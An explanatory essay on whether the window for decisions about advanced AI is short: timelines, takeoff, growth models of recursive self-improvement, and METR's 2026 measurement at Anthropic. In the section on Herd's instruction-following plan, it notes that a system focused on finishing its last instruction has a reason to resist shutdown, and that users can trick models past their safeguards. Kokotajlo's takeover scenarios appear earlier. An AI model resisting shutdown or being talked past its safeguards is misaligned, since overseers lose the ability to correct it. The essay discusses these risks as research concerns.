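# Is the Critical Window for AI Decisions Really Short, or Is the Urgency Overstated?

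## What is the critical window, and why would a short one justify quick decisions by a few people?

The critical window is the period in which people can still make and change choices about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), before events or the technology settle them. These choices include what goals a very capable AI system should pursue, who may give it orders, how many such systems may exist and how fast companies may build better ones. Some researchers and company leaders think the window will close within a few years. Some people conclude that there is too little time for wide public deliberation, so a small group must settle on a narrow aim now, typically building AI that follows instructions, and leave the larger questions for later. Critics reply that nobody knows the deadline, that people can change it, and that talk of urgency is itself harmful.

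Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do more or less all the intellectual work a person can do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. Writers in this debate use both terms loosely, and that alone causes some of the disagreement about deadlines.

### Timelines, takeoff and lock-in

Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability, such as AGI. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from matching human experts to far exceeding them, and a fast takeoff is a short one. The critical window depends on both, so an early date for AGI does not by itself mean a short window.

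As a hypothetical example, suppose AGI arrives at the end of 2027 and takes six years to become superintelligent. That leaves seven years from December 2026. If AGI instead arrives at the end of 2030 and takes three months, that leaves four years and three months, even though AGI arrives three years later. The difference is larger for anyone who wants to see human-level AI at work before making rules for it, because they would have six years to watch it in the first case and three months in the second.

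Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, makes a similar comparison with the arrival date held constant. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On a fast view, AI speeds up AI research so much that it is far beyond humans within months, and soon afterwards it produces technologies that would have taken people centuries. On a slow view, the same change takes years because the feedback loop also needs machines to take over the physical side of AI production. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, with AI speeding up research modestly or only keeping it from stagnating. People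 with these different views could agree on the date of AGI and still disagree completely about how much time is left.

She adds a caution that applies to the invented figures above. People who expect a slow takeoff should usually expect it to start later too, so an early arrival with a slow takeoff is a less natural combination than it looks. People who expect AGI within a year or two also tend to mean a milder kind of AGI, which lengthens the takeoff they forecast.

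The window can also close before AGI exists. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that what matters is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. That could come years before any famous milestone. In one of his examples, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition to slowing them cannot be overcome. In another, AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo allows that people may lose this influence over several years rather than on a single day.

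His cases suggest that each decision has its own window, so asking how long the window is only makes sense for a specific decision. For example, the chance to build a political coalition may pass while engineers can still retrain any model.

A critical window closes when an early choice becomes locked in, meaning that nobody can in practice reverse it, even if it is reversible in principle. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson points out that many small choices, correlated across people and over time, add up within a few decades to changes that people could undo only with enormous difficulty. He regards this as quite ordinary. The worry about AI is that a few people could make equally lasting changes in a year or two.

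### The case for speed, premise by premise

As a chain of premises, the case for quick decisions by a few people runs like this:

1. Very capable AI is near.
2. It will improve fast once it does AI research.
3. Rival companies and states will not wait.
4. Early choices about the first very capable systems will lock in.
5. Broad deliberation takes longer than the window.
6. Therefore a few people should settle a narrow aim now.

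Prominent people in the field hold the premises about nearness and speed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Such forecasts do shift. In February 2026, two members of the group had measured progress at about 65 per cent of the pace in their earlier scenario (Lifland and Kokotajlo, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, believes that recursive self-improvement has begun across the industry, with AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he dates the acceleration to roughly the summer of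 2026. Researchers use growth models to study how far such a loop can run.

Rivalry adds pressure to decide quickly, because a developer that stops to consult the public may lose its place to one that does not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei applies this to states, arguing that authoritarian governments must not build powerful AI first. Companies within one country face the same pressure, which writers call race dynamics.

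The philosopher William MacAskill describes one way lock-in could happen. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he describes society handing more and more decisions to AI systems with wide discretion, while a handful of companies decide how the systems will use that discretion. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, adds that only a handful of people inside those companies do this work, and MacAskill agrees. On this account, a few people are already settling the character of widely used AI, whether or not anyone has argued that they should.

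Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* states the premise about slow deliberation most plainly. Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei thinks that in that time AI could go from a toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He also grants that legislation is often slow for good reasons, since governments hold grave powers and should not use them hastily.

Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion needs more support. Lock-in is as much a reason for care as for speed, because a permanent mistake does more harm than a temporary one. Deciding early also means deciding with less knowledge. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could say what form the risks would take, so laws written then might well have missed them and produced only pointless paperwork. Anthropic therefore supported transparency rules, which kept options open. The case for letting a few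 people decide now because time is short also assumes that the narrow aim will not itself lock in anything important, that those few will decide tolerably well, and that nobody can lengthen the window without unacceptable sacrifices. The best-developed attempt to meet the first condition is a plan for AI that obeys.

### Build AI that obeys, and decide on values later

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Researchers have often taken those goals to be the full range of human values. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Seth Herd (2024) proposes that developers aim for something narrower, a system whose central goal is to follow instructions from its principal, an authorised person. They could then put off value specification, the task of deciding which values or goals a very capable AI should ultimately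 serve.

Herd uses obedience to mean "do what I mean and check", as a good employee would, rather than following orders literally. A good employee told to raise sales of one product does not do it by ruining sales of another, and one told to open a European division comes back with possible plans before committing the budget. The system's goal also has to cover instructions the principal has not yet given, because a system that aimed only to carry out its latest order would have a motive to prevent the next one.

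The plan then goes in rounds:

- The developers instruct the system to tell them the truth about its goals, and test its answers with interpretability methods, which are techniques for examining what goes on inside a model.
- They ask how it would interpret various commands, and order it to check with them before doing anything of consequence.
- They ask it where its own alignment is likely to fail. If they dislike the answers they shut it down and re-engineer it.
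- They repeat all this as the system becomes more capable.

Herd hopes that partial alignment can grow into full alignment, because a system that follows instructions even roughly can help correct its own faults. Nobody has to solve ethics before switching it on. This appeals to people who argue from urgency, because a small group can quickly choose to make a system obedient, and that choice appears to leave the question of values open.

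The plan fits awkwardly with the urgency, though. Herd says that it suits a slow takeoff, by which he means months or years between near-human and superhuman AI, and that the risks might rule it out in a fast one. The rounds of questioning take time, so the plan works only if the window is too short for public deliberation but long enough for repeated testing and rebuilding. Anyone who defends the plan by pointing to an explosive takeoff is therefore assuming that it won't have the time it needs.

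A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd thought the approach was both harder and more likely than he had first believed. He counts being the "default choice on short timelines" among its strengths. One of the problems he lists undermines its main appeal: a system whose goal is to complete its last instruction has a reason to resist shutdown, which would leave the task undone. He proposes ranking the system's standing orders, so that shutting down when told to comes first, then staying open to new instructions, then carrying out the latest one. He admits that this feels like a clumsy hack. Companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests and to solve hard problems, and Herd cannot predict how a system that learns from experience would reconcile those aims with obedience. Users who know how to trick a model past its safeguards could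 also give it their own orders.

The remaining difficulty is that an obedient system is only as good as the person instructing it, and this problem gets worse as more people control such systems. In the comments on the 2024 post, Herd writes that if every ordinary user had an AGI able to improve itself, everyone would die. Control by a few is therefore part of his design, and not only because time is short. In his optimistic case, major governments agree to outlaw further AGI of this kind and enforce the ban with the superior AI they already have. He calls this prospect creepy but prefers it to the alternatives he thinks realistic.

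It is hard to see a ban of that sort as a narrow decision, because it would settle who holds power over the most capable technology in existence and give those people the means to keep it. Obedience postpones the question of values but settles who rules, at least for the time being. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related argument that solving obedience first could raise the risk of catastrophe, and that the target should be values that a society has determined democratically. *Intent alignment seems incoherent* raises a more philosophical objection. People have conflicting urges, so a system that has to work out what its principal intends may need much of the theory of human values that the plan was meant to put off. Herd's answer would be to make the system ask, which helps with a sales campaign but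 helps less where the principal does not know the answer either.

### The long reflection

For the question of final values, Herd points to a "long reflection", an idea that MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides humanity's future into three phases. People first reduce the risk of extinction or permanent collapse to a low level and keep it there. Then they take their time to work out what they truly want. They act on a scale that could lock in the long-term future only after that. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths for the middle phase, from centuries to millions of years.

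Those figures show that whether deliberation takes longer than the window depends on what deliberation means. If it means settling what is of ultimate value, it would take longer than the window on any forecast of AI that anyone defends, and would do so even if AGI were a hundred years away. If it means passing a law on the testing of AI models, it would take several years by Amodei's estimate, though whether a determined legislature could act faster is an open question. Most of what people mean by public consent is much closer to passing a law than to a long reflection lasting millions of years, so advocates of quick decisions need to show that legislation, and not just the long reflection, would take longer than the window.

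Critics doubt that the order of the phases makes sense. To make the world safe enough for a long reflection, people would probably have to make large, irreversible decisions about matters such as global governance, which the reflection was supposed to consider. Hanson adds that preventing irreversible change for centuries would require coordination strong enough to count as world government. People would grow used to a static world, and if ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever, so the long reflection might itself become a lock-in. Hanson does accept that people might slow change in a few areas, for limited times, to think about especially important actions, and little in the 2026 debate about AI requires more than that.

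MacAskill has since moved to a broader idea. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he recommends aiming for a "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society can steer towards a very good future without yet knowing which one. The long reflection is one candidate. The conditions he lists include very low catastrophic risk, keeping many futures possible and structuring debate so that better arguments win over time. By that standard, a decision made by a few people today is acceptable only if larger groups can overturn it later.

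### The same deadline can be a reason to slow down

Suppose everyone agreed that the window was three years. They could have fewer people decide a smaller question within that time, or they could slow the technology to lengthen the window so that more people could take part.

Several of the people most convinced that time is short see a case for slowing AI development. Lifland and colleagues conclude from their 2027 forecast that it is "incredibly urgent" to pause development or slow it substantially, because companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher before setting it to improve itself. Amodei says that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk and would give the public time to deliberate. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but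 he now thinks they are an excellent subject of study. Herd also concedes that pausing is probably wiser than the plan he defends, which he expects developers to try anyway.

Amodei and Lifland differ over rivals and over how much time safety needs. Amodei supports pacing, or deliberately slowing the advance of AI capabilities without stopping development, but he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed set on racing, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

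So a short window favours decisions by a few people only if slowing down is impossible or would do more damage than deciding badly. Most versions of the argument have to rely on the premise about rivals to show this.

### Where the critics attack

One group of critics thinks the window is longer than the argument assumes, or that people can lengthen it. The sceptics in Cotra's account accept early AGI but deny that it will transform the world quickly. Matthew Barnett, replying to Herd in the comments on the 2024 post, expects competition among many AI systems and their owners to continue indefinitely, because no single agent has ever won control of everything and new technology tends to spread. If so, there may be no single moment at which the first developers settle the future. Herd answers that self-improvement makes this competition different, like a chess game in which one of the moves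 gives your pieces new powers, and that an early leader might then stay ahead. Both arguments rest mostly on analogy. Critics who think the window can be moved need not take a side, because they think its timing depends on what companies and governments choose to do.

The other criticism is that claims of urgency do harm even when the people making them are sincere. Herd accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging that spreading the belief that humans can control superintelligence gives companies and states more reason to race for it. A warning that rivals will not wait may then come true because people believe it and act on it. Claims of urgency can also serve the people who make them. Political scientists call it securitisation when someone presents an issue as a threat to survival so that the public accepts measures outside normal politics, and the claim that a window is closing is well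 suited to that use. Herd observes that the people who will choose the aim of the first AGI have an extra motive to believe in obedience, since it would leave them in control. That motive is a reason for others to check their belief, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Much of this dispute is about questions of fact, and evidence can already help answer some of them. The length of takeoff matters most, since a takeoff of several years would leave time both to test obedient AI and to pass ordinary legislation, while one of a few weeks might leave time for neither. It also matters whether Chinese and American developers would refuse to slow down if the other side offered to, and how large a lead a slower country would give up. Other open questions are how quickly legislatures and publics can act when they try, and which early choices about AI have so far proved hard to reverse. The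 claim that urgency feeds the race needs separate evidence that companies or governments sped up because of what others told them about the deadline.

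## How fast could AI improve once it does its own research?

The length of takeoff depends largely on a feedback loop inside AI research. Companies make AI better by using more computer chips and by finding better algorithms, the methods for training and running their models. More chips require factories, electricity and money. Better algorithms require researchers, and AI increasingly does researchers' work. If the stock of chips stays fixed, the loop runs as follows:

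1. AI systems working as researchers find a better algorithm.
2. The same chips now do more useful work. Researchers describe this as a rise in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.
3. The company uses the gain to run more copies of its AI researchers, to train more capable ones, or both.
4. The larger and better workforce looks for the next algorithm.

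A software intelligence explosion occurs if this loop keeps speeding up without more chips or human researchers. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that it might not, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and new ideas become harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of discoveries that AI researchers cannot make again, which are removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. The loop speeds up only if the workforce grows fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty of the work.

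### The growth model

Most studies of this loop start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for the level of software, so that when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much. The growth rate of A, in per cent per month, depends on research effort R and on how far software has already come:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the return to research effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort makes software improve twice as fast. Economists usually set it at 1 or below, because people working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A grows. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given effort produces.

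Suppose AI now does all the research. When A doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

The ratio r = λ/β determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. If r is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

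Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. At λ = 2, the doublings take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and the total never passes 12 months, however many doublings there are. At λ = 1.2, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before, and the total approaches about 46 months. At λ = 0.8, each takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before, and the total grows without limit.

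| λ (with β = 1) | Ten doublings of A (about 1,000-fold) | Twenty doublings (about a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 35 months | 43 months |
| 1 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 10 years | 50 years |

Taken literally, the equation sends A to infinity after 12 months in the first case, but real limits would stop it well before that. For example, if a program already uses half of what a chip can do, better code can at most double its speed. Even so, the rows diverge long before A reaches infinity. Lowering r from 1.2 to 0.8, a change smaller than the error in any published estimate, lengthens the time to a thousandfold improvement from three years to ten, and the time to a millionfold improvement from under four years to fifty.

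These times depend on more than the ratio. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, r is again 2, but the doublings add up to about 20 months rather than 12. The times also depend on the starting speed. A first doubling of six months is a little faster than the historical pace that Cunningham and colleagues use, in which algorithmic efficiency triples every year, or doubles every seven or eight months. A company that deployed a very large AI workforce all at once might start much faster. If the first doubling took one month, ten doublings at λ = 0.8 would take only 20 months, even though each would take longer than the one before.

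### Why chips could hold up the loop

Researchers find algorithms partly by training models to test ideas, which requires chips. If the AI workforce grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, a long queue for experiments may form. How much this slows progress depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. It is roughly the percentage by which firms shift their mix of two inputs when the relative price changes by 1 per cent. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are called substitutes, because plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. If the elasticity is below 1, they are complements, and a surplus of one is of little use without more of the other.

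The middle case, with an elasticity of 1, is the Cobb-Douglas formula. If labour L and chips K have equal weight, research output is L^0.5 × K^0.5. With the same chips, ten times the labour then gives about 3.2 times the output (√10), and a hundred times the labour gives 10 times the output. Each added unit of labour raises output by less than the one before, but output has no ceiling.

With an elasticity of 2/3, adding labour can make research at most four times as fast on the original chips. The formula for output becomes (0.5 × L^−0.5 + 0.5 × K^−0.5)^−2. With K held at 1, ten times the labour gives about 2.3 times the output, and a hundred times gives about 3.3. As L grows without limit, its term approaches zero and output approaches 0.5^−2, or 4.

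Even the milder formula, Cobb-Douglas, weakens the feedback loop considerably. With equal weights, it halves the λ that applies to AI labour. If λ falls from 2 to 1, ten doublings take five years instead of one. If it falls from 1.2 to 0.6, they take more than 23 years.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) runs the same arithmetic in reverse to estimate how much AI must be speeding up researchers at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier. Because progress also comes from chips, researchers would have to improve algorithms two to three times as fast to explain that doubling. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, the boost to labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's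 estimate to perhaps ten times, a figure she calls very uncertain. She stresses that this means speeding up each researcher, as if they had ten days for every ordinary day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because a team of ten does not get ten times as much done as one person.

If the elasticity is below 1, the loop must eventually fade for any ordinary values of λ and β. Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions for an explosion in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* When labour and chips are substitutes, λ only has to be greater than β, as in the simple model. Under Cobb-Douglas, λ times labour's weight must be greater than β. When they are complements (an elasticity below 1), β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and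 Wu find implausible.

Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, have argued from complementarity that a software-driven acceleration would last only until computing power ran short. In a passage quoted by Tom Davidson of Forethought, they say that how long this takes depends on how strong the complementarity is, and that they know of no good estimate of its strength. Davidson calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that even with an elasticity of about 0.83, well below 1, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times.

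That ceiling still allows a lot of progress in a short time. Suppose human researchers would need six months for the next doubling of A, β is 1, and AI labour immediately raises the pace to the thirtyfold ceiling. The first doubling takes six days. Research effort can't rise any further, so each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The first five doublings, a 32-fold gain, take about six months, and the next five take about 16 years. Economists would say that this loop fizzles out, but most of the rapid progress would be over before a government that needed two years to pass a law could act.

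History gives some reason to doubt that the ceiling is low. The ratio of labour to computing power in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude. If the two were strong complements, the scarcer one should already have brought progress almost to a halt, but it hasn't. The argument is weaker if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Those experiments have become more expensive as the models have grown, so they can stay scarce even if chips become plentiful.

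### What past progress implies about r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency doubles twice while effort doubles once, r is 2. Forethought published two such estimates in 2025. Daniel Eth and Davidson compared doubling times in particular areas of AI with the growth of research inputs. Davidson and Thomas Houlden worked from computer vision, in which AI learns to interpret images. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho had earlier studied computer chess, in *Estimating idea production* (2024). Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, counted published papers as a stand-in for research effort and produced estimates for language models and for vision. Tadepalli sets these beside a new estimate for the efficiency of running AI models:

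| Estimate | Evidence from | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of AI | none | 1–4 |

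Most of the central values are above 1, which favours acceleration, but four of the six ranges extend from below 1 to above it. Davidson and Houlden's range is wide enough to include both an explosion within a year and progress that slows from the start.

Measures of research effort are poor and can err in either direction. A count of papers on language leaves out work in other fields, even though the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a technique inspired by computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think that academic research has probably grown more slowly than research in companies, so including academic research would make total effort grow more slowly, which would raise r.

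Counting chips as part of research effort, by contrast, lowers r. Ho and Whitfill also estimate r using figures from OpenAI since late 2022. In logarithmic terms, software efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year, spending on computing by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. They give computing a weight of about two thirds, its rough share of research spending, so effort grew by about 1.15 a year and r is about 0.96. If staff were the only input, r would be 1.3. So r can fall on either side of the threshold, depending on what counts as research effort.

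They then account for the bottleneck. In a software intelligence explosion, AI labour multiplies but the chips do not, so only labour, which has a one-third weight under Cobb-Douglas, strengthens the feedback loop. This divides every estimate of r by three, which brings all their central values below 1. The language-model estimate, for example, falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

This seriously weakens predictions of an explosion based on the unadjusted estimates. But dividing by three is right only if Cobb-Douglas is the right formula. If labour and chips substitute for each other more easily than Cobb-Douglas assumes, labour's weight rises as AI researchers multiply, and the reduction eventually disappears. If they substitute less easily, the reduction grows. So an estimate of r is of little use without an estimate of the elasticity of substitution.

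### Can thinking replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from what AI companies bought. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing became far cheaper relative to wages. Computing and labor are substitutes if the companies responded by using much more computing per employee, and complements if they barely changed the mix.

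The first specification assumes that companies combine labour with research computing of any kind. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which makes labour and computing strong substitutes and a software intelligence explosion at least possible. The second specification assumes that researchers need experiments near the size of the latest models. These have become more expensive relative to wages, because training runs have grown faster than computing has become cheaper. This specification gives an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements, so adding AI researchers would not speed up progress without more large experiments.

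The data are not enough to determine which specification is right. The second is more intuitive, since a trick that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu also note that if the first were correct, adding the size of training runs should have made no difference, but it made a large one. However, they had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always one third of the computing used for training. This makes the number of large experiments the same for every company and year, so in the second specification only headcount can respond to prices. They acknowledge that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong. The one-third ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went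 to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs.

People who expect an explosion also answer the second specification by pointing out that skilled researchers can learn from small experiments. If results from a model one thousandth of the full size carry over reliably, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test would take. A fixed advantage would only raise the starting level, without changing the conditions for an explosion. But if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting full-size results from small tests, they would keep learning more from the same chips. Nobody has measured whether they would keep improving in this way.

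Some evidence about which algorithms matter supports the sceptics. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab examined whether software could advance quickly enough for a fast takeoff. They found that the improvements that help most in large models also take the most computing power to find and confirm. In another 2025 study, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that changes whose benefit depends on scale account for a factor of 2,700 in the 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 from changes that would have helped at any size. If future discoveries are similar, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might find excellent algorithms for models too large for them to train.

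Cunningham and colleagues suggest another interpretation. Companies were enlarging their models throughout those years, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. If the chip supply were fixed, they would look for other methods. We don't know whether enough of those exist, and past data offer little evidence because the chip supply has never stayed fixed for long.

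### Estimates from autumn 2026

Both of the main 2026 studies try to assess whether the loop is strong enough now, while people still do part of the research. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that the standard model treats large numbers of weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the company spreads the same AI labour over more tasks.

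To measure capability, Tadepalli uses METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete half the time, where a task's length is the time a skilled person would need. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days, and software accounts for a little under half of that growth. Tadepalli also assumes a particular split of research work between short and long tasks, under which each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. This gives a return of 3.45 for capability, far above the threshold of 1. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, because efficiency has grown barely faster than research staff. Reducing that return by about 6 per cent would bring it to 1 and rule out an explosion in this model.

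Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs across plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The simulations are more useful for showing that much of the uncertainty comes from efficiency growth, estimates of which range from about 9 per cent a year to more than threefold a year. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

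The 49 per cent figure doesn't account for the dispute about chips. Tadepalli's model includes the computing needed to run AI researchers but not the computing that experiments use, which probably makes an explosion look more likely than it is. The model also doesn't separately account for AI that chooses research directions better than any human, which makes an explosion look less likely than it is. Some forecasters expect that ability to drive most of the acceleration.

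Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the loop by multiplying three quantities. The first is the return to research, which they put at about 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the gain in capability from more effective compute. Each doubling has added about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The third is how much each extra point raises the productivity of AI research. Given the first two values, progress sustains its own acceleration if each point raises that productivity by at least 15 per cent.

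Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation of the actual figure. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and its staff estimated in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is very likely too high, but even if it is right, productivity rose by only 9 per cent for each point. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but appeared to be getting stronger.

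An average over the whole period probably understates the recent figure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) notes that the coding speed-up reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, so most of the increase came late. The calculation also predates METR's finding at Anthropic. But faster coding does not speed up all research equally, and the threshold applies to research as a whole. The loop could be close to self-sustaining by now, but surveys of how productive people feel are weak evidence either way.

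### Delays and boosts outside the equations

In the simple equations, A rises as soon as someone finds a better algorithm. In practice, a company often has to train a new model before it can use the discovery. When Lifland and colleagues added this step to their forecasting model in August 2026, its estimated chance of a very fast takeoff fell. Some research steps also take time no matter how many workers there are. As Ho and Whitfill put it, even infinitely many Alec Radfords could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

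Progress may also come in spurts. AI is likely to help most where it can easily check its results, for example in making existing code run faster. Suppose the total cost of training is the sum of the costs of two processes, and AI improves only one of them. The total falls quickly at first, but once that process costs almost nothing, improving it further barely lowers the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts and note that a lack of good training data could have a similar effect. Acceleration at the beginning of takeoff would therefore be weak evidence that it will last.

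The assumption that the stock of chips stays fixed also fails over longer periods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and AI companies that earn more can buy more of them. At that rate, the stock would grow by about a third during a three-month takeoff but almost 400-fold during a five-year one. Over five years, the extra chips would give a large boost to a software feedback loop that had faded on its own. An r below 1 is therefore stronger evidence against a window of a few months than for one of several decades.

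These estimates are consistent with a short window but don't show that there will be one. For the loop itself to produce a takeoff of about a year, either r has to be well above 1 after subtracting the effect of scarce experiments, or the starting speed has to be so high that even a fading loop changes a great deal. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that would test this directly, such as giving researchers computing budgets at random and comparing what they discover. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies ask their research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, and how much faster with twice the chips.

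## What does the evidence of 2026 say about how soon?

The closest thing to a direct measurement of the feedback loop comes from METR's work inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, including results for unreleased models. The reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the public had mostly had to rely on AI companies for such details.

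### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index as its main measure. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

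| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Same question, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95 per cent interval mainly reflects how much the scores scatter around the trend. The choice of method affects the estimate at least as much, and at the low end of METR's alternatives the acceleration almost disappears. METR gives two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so comparing its scores with theirs would understate its progress.

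METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it calls this guess substantially uncertain. It is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, when the pace first picked up.

Lifland and colleagues combine these judgements to estimate that AI now makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Taking 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same answer (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The same calculation with the all-developer figure of 1.4 gives about 1.3 (1.4^0.8).

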